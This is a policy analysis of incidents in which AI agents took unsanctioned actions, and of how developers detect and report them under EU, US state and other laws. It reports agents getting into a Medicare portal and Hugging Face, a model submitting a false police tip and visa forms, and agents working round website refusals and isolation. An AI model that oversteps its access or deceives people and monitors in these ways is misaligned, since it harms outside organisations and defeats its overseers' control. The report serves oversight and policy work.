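| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Services Australia received an email on 10 September | OpenAI, in a later review | Detection, then the decision to notify |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July | The victim | Detection by OpenAI |
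| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Police heard on 7 October | Anthropic | Detection |
| Anthropic agents' US visa forms | May to August | Unclear | Press reports in October | Unclear | Probably detection |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | Unclear | Unclear, about four months in all |

The Hugging Face breach had the shortest delay, because the victim detected it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI could have noticed earlier without knowing anything about Hugging Face's network. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. An alert on that traffic would have shown that the isolation had failed.

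In the Philadelphia case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". No test of dangerous capabilities would have revealed this risk, because filling in a form takes no special ability.

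The police site marked the AI model's false homicide tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to report it. Telling the police within an hour of the discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay to 72 days, so only faster detection could have made a large difference. Anthropic says it now has tools that detect and block such behaviour automatically, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In the Medicare case, by contrast, a same-day notice would have saved about a month.

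Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026), which cites the New York Times. If Anthropic had noticed the first application quickly, it could presumably have prevented most of the rest. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company had already disclosed on 9 October that a model had sent forms to a government website, which the company didn't name. Those forms may have been the visa applications.

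Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Medicare breach fits this description, since the portal had first denied the model some of the information it requested. This suggests that a website's refusal of an agent's request could serve as a simple alert. The monitor could then watch the agent's next actions more closely, or pause the agent until someone has reviewed the case.

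The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to how many have occurred. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally is over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Many of these accounts come from companies searching old logs after the Hugging Face breach, so a company that searched less thoroughly would have disclosed less and looked safer.

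### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's tests in July 2026 recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 15 per cent. The affected runs averaged nearly two actions each, so it would be a mistake to treat the actions as 19 independent events.

This doesn't mean that a product built on the same models would misbehave in 8 per cent of its conversations. Testers deliberately give an agent reasons to overstep, often with the safeguards off, whereas most customers make requests that give it much less reason to, such as summarising a meeting. To estimate a product's failure rate, the developer would need a random sample of ordinary use and a reliable way to find the failures in it.

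At a rate of 8 per cent, a laboratory that made 1,000 similar runs a week would have about 80 cases to deal with each week, too many to leave for a review months later.

### What the American agencies recommend

On 16 October, the US standards agency NIST (through CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

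The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits, even if nobody outside is harmed. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

Older definitions didn't fit control incidents well, because an AI system is the source of the incident, whereas a conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing definitions did not suit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The new definition also covers acts that aren't hacking, such as an unauthorised payment.

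Some cases are still hard to classify. The false tip broke no explicit instruction, so it counts only if a ban on lying to the police was an implied limit and the action was "significant". The police site caught the tip as spam, but that does not make it a near miss, because the agent had already acted.

The practices follow an incident through five stages:

- **Prepare.** Developers limit what agents can reach, state the scope of each task, write severity levels for incidents and near misses, and rehearse their response. They also set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. The agencies tell them to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.
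- **Detect.** Developers monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They plant *canaries*, decoys in places where no agent should be, which raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Agents must not be able to alter the monitors or the logs.
- **Respond.** Developers stop the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials an agent obtained and preserve the evidence.
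- **Recover.** Before restarting, they check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If it happened during training, they avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.
- **Report.** They tell the affected parties, meet their legal duties, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA.

A strict list of permitted websites might have kept OpenAI's model out of the Medicare portal's internal files, but it would have made Anthropic's test impossible, because that test needed random web pages. A gateway that let the model read pages and fill in forms but stopped it from submitting them would have suited that test better.

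The National Law Review gives the most detailed account of the evidence to keep, which serves several purposes:

| Evidence | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints from training | Whether the same version does it again, and when the behaviour arose |
| Time-stamped records of actions, tool use and written reasoning | The order of events, and the reasons the model wrote down |
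| Actions that the controls rejected | Near misses and earlier attempts |
| Network and test environment logs | Which outside systems the agent reached, and so who needs a notice |
| The test environment itself | Whether a wrong setting opened the way |

According to the National Law Review, the logs should be tamper-resistant, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Using a different family helps because models may miss the kinds of mistakes their own family makes.

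Keeping every prompt and tool record is risky because they can contain private or secret information. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out the conflict between preserving these records for investigators and protecting what they contain, according to MeriTalk. A developer could keep full records of its own tests for a long time, since they contain little customer data, and apply stricter limits to records of public use.

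### Near misses

A near miss can give warning while there is still time to act. Shortly before the Medicare breach, the same OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. This was a near miss for the institute but arguably already a control incident for OpenAI, because an agent doing statistical research had tried to get past another organisation's access controls. An automatic alert on the failed attempt might have stopped the agent before it turned to Medicare.

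Near misses are also useful because they should be more common than successful attempts. Suppose an agent fails ten times for every success, and a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each failed attempt. If the catches are independent, the chance of at least one warning before the success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot in the monitor, the chance may be no better than 20 per cent.

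Companies have less reason to report near misses than incidents, because no victim will complain if they stay silent and a list of near misses can look like a list of failures. A less formal channel may suit near misses better. A presentation at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes *information sharing*, a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, from *incident reporting*, a formal notice to a designated authority. Developers could use information sharing for most near misses and save formal notices for those that reveal a danger to somebody in particular.

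### Where the victims come in

The Mitiga co-founder objects that the American practices are for companies that run agents, although the victims in the recent cases weren't running any. He also points out that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An organisation whose files an agent has deleted suffers the same harm whether or not a hidden instruction prompted the deletion.

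The first part of this is somewhat too harsh. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want developers to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. But the practices are voluntary, and they give an organisation like Services Australia little guidance on finding an agent in its own systems. The author's company also works in incident response, so it may benefit if more organisations worry about this.

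His most useful point is about logs, which many organisations delete after 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had about a week to save the relevant logs when OpenAI's email arrived, and a company that Gemini entered in May would probably have lost its logs of the entry by September. Potential victims should therefore keep the logs of their most important systems for longer, perhaps a year. They can also publish a security contact and have someone read its messages every day, including weekends.

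Contracts can't solve the whole problem. Participants in the May workshop wanted contracts between AI vendors and their customers to include stronger terms about incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would help a bank that buys an agent, but they wouldn't cover the Philadelphia police, who were not acting as Anthropic's customer when its model sent them a form.

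### When users misuse a model

The new definitions exclude harm that a person tells a model to cause. The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 was directing the model, so its attacks would not count as control incidents. NIST is considering covering misuse and malfunction in a separate part of its incident guidance, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadline.

Finding misuse on a public service also differs from monitoring a developer's own tests, where the developer can forbid whole categories of action and stop any run that attempts one. A public user who asks for help with a network scan may be a thief or the network's owner. A filter that scores one message at a time would also miss an attack split into harmless-looking jobs, as the espionage group's was. A developer needs to look at an account's activity over days, and at groups of accounts that share a payment card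 or a network address.

False alarms are a serious problem because so few users are criminals. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious crime. An automatic filter flags 90 of them, but also one in every thousand innocent users. That adds about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is planning a serious crime.

A second, slower check can make the list manageable. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and only 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 criminals and about 100 innocent users remain. That leaves about 181 cases, few enough for people to read, but the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 criminals. The second check will work less well if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging crime novelists.

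Speed and accuracy conflict here, but a developer can tighten restrictions as it becomes more certain of misuse. It might slow down a suspicious account at once, block certain functions after a second check, and close the account only after a person has reviewed it.

Privacy limits how much of users' conversations a developer should read. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and a reviewer who reads a whole history to assess one threat will see much of that. Users who know that staff read conversations freely may also move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Developers could have reviewers start with the flagged passages and require a second person's approval to read more.

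### Telling police in another country

Closing an account may not stop a crime, and the developer can no longer see what the person is planning. So in serious cases the developer also has to decide whether to tell the police, who may be in another country.

Suppose a developer in country A has a user who seems to be in country C. The user gives the model a former colleague's name, describes her route home, and asks how to buy a gun without a licence. The user might be writing a thriller, and the network address that points to C might be false. If the developer waits until it is certain that an attack is imminent, it will miss people who prepare for months. If it had forwarded all 181 cases in the example above without reading them, more than half of its reports would have been about innocent people, and a visit from armed police would put them in danger.

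A reasonable test would combine how specific the threat is with how much harm it could do. A threat with no date would still justify a report if the writer named a victim, took a practical step such as looking for a weapon, and seemed to mean it. An angry remark about a politician would not justify a report. The developer should write the test in advance so that its staff don't have to invent a standard during an emergency, as OpenAI's staff did in August.

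For a threat to somebody's life, the developer should contact the police in C directly, because going through the authorities in A adds delay. The developer needs a police number that someone answers at night, and should confirm that an officer has read the message. The first report can include only the threat, the likely victim and whatever identifies the user.

In some countries, the police are a danger. A government may call a protest a violent plot, and a developer that reported users without careful review could put a dissident in prison. In such countries, the developer could report to the police only when there is a direct threat to a person's life and a senior lawyer approves, even though this will delay reports. It could also consider warning the threatened person, if it can find her without revealing her location.

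## What the law requires to be reported, to whom and how fast

Four laws limit a frontier model developer's freedom to follow its own rules on when to warn a victim or call the police. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Most other reporting duties that governments discussed in late 2026 were still announcements, plans or bills.

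### Four laws compared

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | All frontier developers |
| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | The same as California | The same as California |
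| To whom | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Clock | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
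| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate clock | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same as California | The same as California |
| Test results | Detailed results in the confidential Model Report | From large developers, public summaries at release and confidential ones on internal use | The same as California | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
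| Publicity for incidents | No duty to publish | Reports are secret, with anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | The same, with totals from 2028 | The same, with totals from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it in May. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment before the bill passed both houses, and Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that it was signed on 6 July.

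The four laws require developers to report incidents within days, but none requires them to report a worrying test result that quickly. None imposes a separate duty to report misuse either. A developer that catches a gang using its model to plan a break-in has to report the case only if it meets the law's definition of an incident.

### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice makes this more precise in its Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives four deadlines for the first report:

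- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a person's death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights under EU law.

The Code gives developers more time to report a death than a network break-in. This order makes sense if the aim is to stop harm that is still spreading, since an intruder in one network may be on the way to the next. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For a death or a disruption of infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to start the deadline.

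The first report covers what the developer knows about the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence. It also states what the developer has done and what it recommends the authorities do. If something is missing, the developer says so and sends the report anyway. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. Rules like these would not have allowed OpenAI to spend 29 days checking its facts about the Medicare breach before sending a first notice.

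The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal points out that the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

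Because the Code is voluntary, its deadlines bind only the developers that sign it. Article 55 still requires other developers to report without "undue delay", but they would have to argue about what that means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. It can also impose the fines in the table. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

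### One definition in three states

Illinois was the third state to use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definitions of a critical safety incident in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois bill are the same. An event counts if it is one of these:

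- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

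Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed. The definition's ranking of harms is also strange. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if one person breaks an arm as a result, but may not have to if the model steals a million private records.

The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it looks, because it applies only when an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A user who asks a model how to buy a gun and describes a former colleague's route home does not meet that definition. New York's regulator says that a 24-hour notice to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

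The three deadlines run from slightly different events. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. If an engineer sees convincing logs on 1 March and the company's lawyers determine on 20 March that an incident occurred, the "or" might let the company argue that it had until 23 March, although the law's purpose suggests 4 March. Illinois law avoids this problem by mentioning only the reasonable belief.

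Penalties are a weak point in all three states. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors but had little revenue would break the law by not reporting an incident, but it would not face these fines. The fines are also small for the companies they cover. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $600 million.

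New York's amending bill, on the State Senate website, requires large developers to register and pay for the new office, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The office can also write further reporting rules, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

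### Illinois's audits

The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the bill, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law itself starts in 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) mentions the audits together with that date. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

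The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, which makes it harder for them to check the redactions.

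The audit checks whether the company follows the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. It doesn't test whether the model is dangerous, and it doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. However, the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company has to follow it. An auditor could discover that a company promised to review its test logs every week but did so only twice a year. If the company had promised only "periodic" reviews, the auditor would find little wrong.

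### The Medicare access under each definition

The Medicare case is a useful test of these laws because it was serious enough for a government to want to know about it. An unreleased OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI had recorded this by 11 August. The table counts each reporting deadline from 11 August, as if all four laws had been in force.

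| Rule | Reportable? | Main reason | Deadline if it were |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Doubtful | A cyberattack is on the list, but the model was unreleased and the breach may not have been "serious" | 16 August |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No injury, no catastrophe and no clear deception of OpenAI | 26 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | The same definition | 14 August |
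| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | The same definition | 14 August |
| Australia's planned law | Probably | The plan covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Not yet decided |

In the American states, the case fails the first part of the definition because nobody touched the model's weights. It fails the third because nobody was hurt, even if OpenAI had lost control of the model. The second is a closer question than it first appears, because an unsupervised cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk under these laws, but reading files on a statistics portal falls far short of the required number of casualties or billion dollars in damage.

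The remaining question is whether the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, as California's definition requires. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the model bypassed safeguards during training, but a model can do that openly, for instance by trying another address after a website refuses it. OpenAI's account describes a model that got round the portal's restrictions. If its logs showed that the model had also hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitors, the incident would come much closer to meeting the definition. California would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

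New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. OpenAI hadn't released this model, so New York would also have to show that some of the development or testing took place there.

In the EU, OpenAI has signed the Code, and the breach fits the five-day category best because the model retrieved credentials and wrote files to a government server. But Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Albanese called the breach minor, which would help OpenAI argue that it wasn't "serious". OpenAI could also argue that the Act's duties don't apply to a model it never placed on the EU market. The Commission might reply that the reporting duties cover a model's whole life, as act legal puts it, particularly if the prototype was a later version of a model already on sale.

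If the model had corrupted prescription records and one patient had been poisoned, all three states would probably treat this as a loss of control causing bodily injury. The 72-hour and 15-day reporting deadlines would then apply, even though the model might have behaved in almost the same way.

The state laws require developers to report incidents to state offices and, in emergencies, to a suitable authority, but do not require them to tell the organisation whose system the model entered. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare access, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to California's Office of Emergency Services without telling anyone in Australia.

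### Clocks that start at discovery

All of these deadlines are counted from when the developer learns about the incident, so the longest lawful delay is the time to detection plus the time allowed for reporting. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare access. If the definitions had covered it, the authorities could lawfully have heard as late as day 69 under California's deadline, day 59 under the Code's or day 57 under New York's. Services Australia actually heard on day 83. The strictest deadline would have shortened that delay by 26 days, to about eight weeks.

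California's rule can even favour a developer that checks its logs less often, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. Suppose one developer checks its logs every day, finds a break-in after one day and reports it to the state 16 days later, on day 17. It has broken the rule. A developer that checks only twice a year could find a similar break-in after 180 days, report it 15 days later, on day 195, and still comply.

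In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors presented the reasonable belief test as an improvement on California's law. The test stops a company from delaying its conclusion once it has the facts, but a company that never checks its logs has no facts on which to base a belief.

Reports from the public may help a little. Anyone can tell DIGIT about a suspected incident, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. If the office passed a credible report to the developer, the developer would know enough for the reporting deadline to start running. But the office has to review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. A victim also has to notice the intrusion before reporting it.

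Including the date of discovery in incident reports would be a simple improvement. The state laws require a form covering when the incident happened, why it qualifies, what occurred and whether it involved internal use. Neither those requirements nor act legal's list of what an EU report must contain includes the date the developer discovered the incident. With both dates, a regulator could see which companies were slow to detect incidents.

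A law could also fine developers for discovering incidents late, but this might discourage them from searching for old ones. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it chose to search old runs after the Hugging Face breach. It seems better to require a minimum standard of monitoring and penalise companies that don't meet it. The Code partly does this, because signatories promise to have processes and staff for tracking incidents before one occurs. Regulators could then excuse an old incident that a company found through a voluntary search and reported promptly.

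### The White House and Congress

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm were "not optional". According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, it called this a critical national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. The statement named no penalty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Axios report of the demand didn't specify how anyone would check compliance.

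A statement like this doesn't create a legal duty. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the visa forms as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary too. It covers internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

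AI companies want government contracts and good relations with the White House, so the statement could still lead them to report more than the law requires. A foreign government can't rely on that, because it has no say in what Washington asks for or passes on.

Bills in Congress would go further. The bill that followed the Hugging Face breach exempts structured tests, so it probably wouldn't cover the Medicare access either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, concerns testing more than incidents. It would make developers of the most powerful models take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

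### Australia's plan and Britain's bill

Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report the Medicare access. According to CNA, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in parliament that the decision to notify was theirs. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review of the breach, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. He also promised a regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

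Many details are missing. Head Topics, which compiles its stories from other outlets' reports, says that the government wants a fixed period for informing affected parties but hasn't said how long. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. If the final law includes a duty to inform affected parties, it will fill a gap in the American state laws. The law's scope will depend on how it defines "misaligned behaviour". A broad definition could cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no hacking, as well as thousands of trivial mistakes.

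Albanese promised only to consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct, although Head Topics announced criminal penalties in its headline. One option is a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. It could apply to a company with poor monitoring even if the company reported promptly after discovery, so it would partly address the problem with reporting deadlines that start at discovery.

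Britain has approached reporting through critical infrastructure. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators of essential services, and some of their technology suppliers, to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. These duties fall mainly on the organisations whose systems are affected. If an AI model caused an intrusion at a water company, the company would have to report it, but the bill would not require the developer to report it on the basis of having built the model alone.

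### China, South Korea and Japan

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. As in the British bill, whoever runs the affected network must report the incident. If a foreign model broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but only after noticing. These rules don't separately require a developer to report dangerous test results.

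South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a compute threshold must manage risks, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the science ministry the results of this work. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

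Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on cooperation. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the Act has no penalties and no deadline for reporting an incident. If OpenAI's model had entered a similar portal in Seoul or Tokyo, OpenAI would have had no reporting deadline under either the Korean or the Japanese AI law.

### One national rule or several state rules

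The main argument for state laws is that the United States has no federal one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it created a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. States can also try different rules and learn from one another. For example, Illinois's audits may show whether outside inspection finds problems that companies' own reports omit.

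The argument against state reporting laws is that each one adds another office, deadline and set of forms. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's policy. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a single, light national standard, because he wanted to avoid "50 discordant" ones. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that would take a court or Congress.

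Reporting incidents under several state laws is not yet much of a burden. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident in January 2027 could write one report within 72 hours and send it to DIGIT, the two Illinois recipients and California's Office of Emergency Services, because the states use the same definition and require nearly the same contents. The burden would be much greater if 20 states each had their own definition, because a company's lawyers would have to check all of them during the three days when its engineers most need to concentrate on the incident.

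A national office could compare reports with secret intelligence and see patterns across states. All three state laws prepare for one by letting developers meet a federal standard instead of the state duty, if the standard is at least roughly as strict. A statute, a regulation or even a guidance document could qualify, and a developer that chose to follow the federal standard would break state law if it failed to comply. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include equivalent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

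A federal law that overrode the states' reporting duties without imposing its own would leave the government knowing less than it does now. One that required reports but copied the states' definition would simplify the paperwork, though OpenAI probably still wouldn't have had to report the Medicare access.

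## Passing reports between countries

A victim abroad may never hear about an incident that a developer has lawfully reported, unless the developer or the office that received the report passes the news on.

### What California and the EU may pass on

The text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces allows California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The provision doesn't list foreign governments or expressly forbid sending them reports, but an official who did so would have to explain why the law allows a recipient it doesn't list.

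Under SB 53, California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they pass a report on. The law doesn't require them to consider people abroad who might be harmed without a warning. A foreign government can't get the report through California's public records law, because incident reports are exempt. The most likely official route is therefore through the US federal government, but the law doesn't specify what the federal government should do with a report it receives.

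Officials in California may not know which country to warn, because the four items the state's form must cover don't include who suffered the harm or where it happened. The EU's Code of Practice does require the report to identify the affected parties.

Whether the EU's AI Office may send a report to a government outside the EU depends on Article 78 of the AI Act, the operative rule on confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page says that everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The recital neither names foreign governments as recipients nor rules them out.

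### The existing channels

A report can also reach another country without going through either office. Six arrangements might help, but only some can be used to send a warning.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Is it binding? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice | A developer and the organisation or state it affected | Whatever the developer decides to tell | Not in the Medicare case | OpenAI's email to Services Australia, about a month after it recorded the breach |
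| Agreements between institutes | Government testing bodies | Research, test results and tools, "as appropriate" | Each institute decides what is appropriate | Joint tests |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | The Forum's own account |
| OECD common framework | Countries that choose to adopt it | Nothing by itself, since it is a format for reports | No | Still a proposal for linking national systems in November 2026 |
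| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Developers of advanced AI | Accounts of how they manage risk | Voluntary | Designed for comparing practices, not for sending warnings |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | AI incidents | Unclear | New in September 2026 |

Direct notice to a foreign government should be the fastest route, because no other office has to approve it. But companies have mostly promised to tell their own governments, if anyone. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a serious risk that it hadn't reduced. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and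 misuse to the Chinese authorities.

All members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement allows them to share information about ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

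The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and lists nine permitted uses of what members learn, including improving safeguards, monitoring and evaluations, and preparing for incidents. The list doesn't include warning a foreign government or an outside company. A member that learned through the agreement that a competitor's model could stop water pumps might therefore need permission before telling country C. The Forum is still exploring sharing information with governments.

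The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their systems safer. It doesn't say how many items they exchanged or describe an attack that the exchange prevented. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also noted that few details of the mechanism were public. The agreement has probably helped its members, but outsiders can't tell how much.

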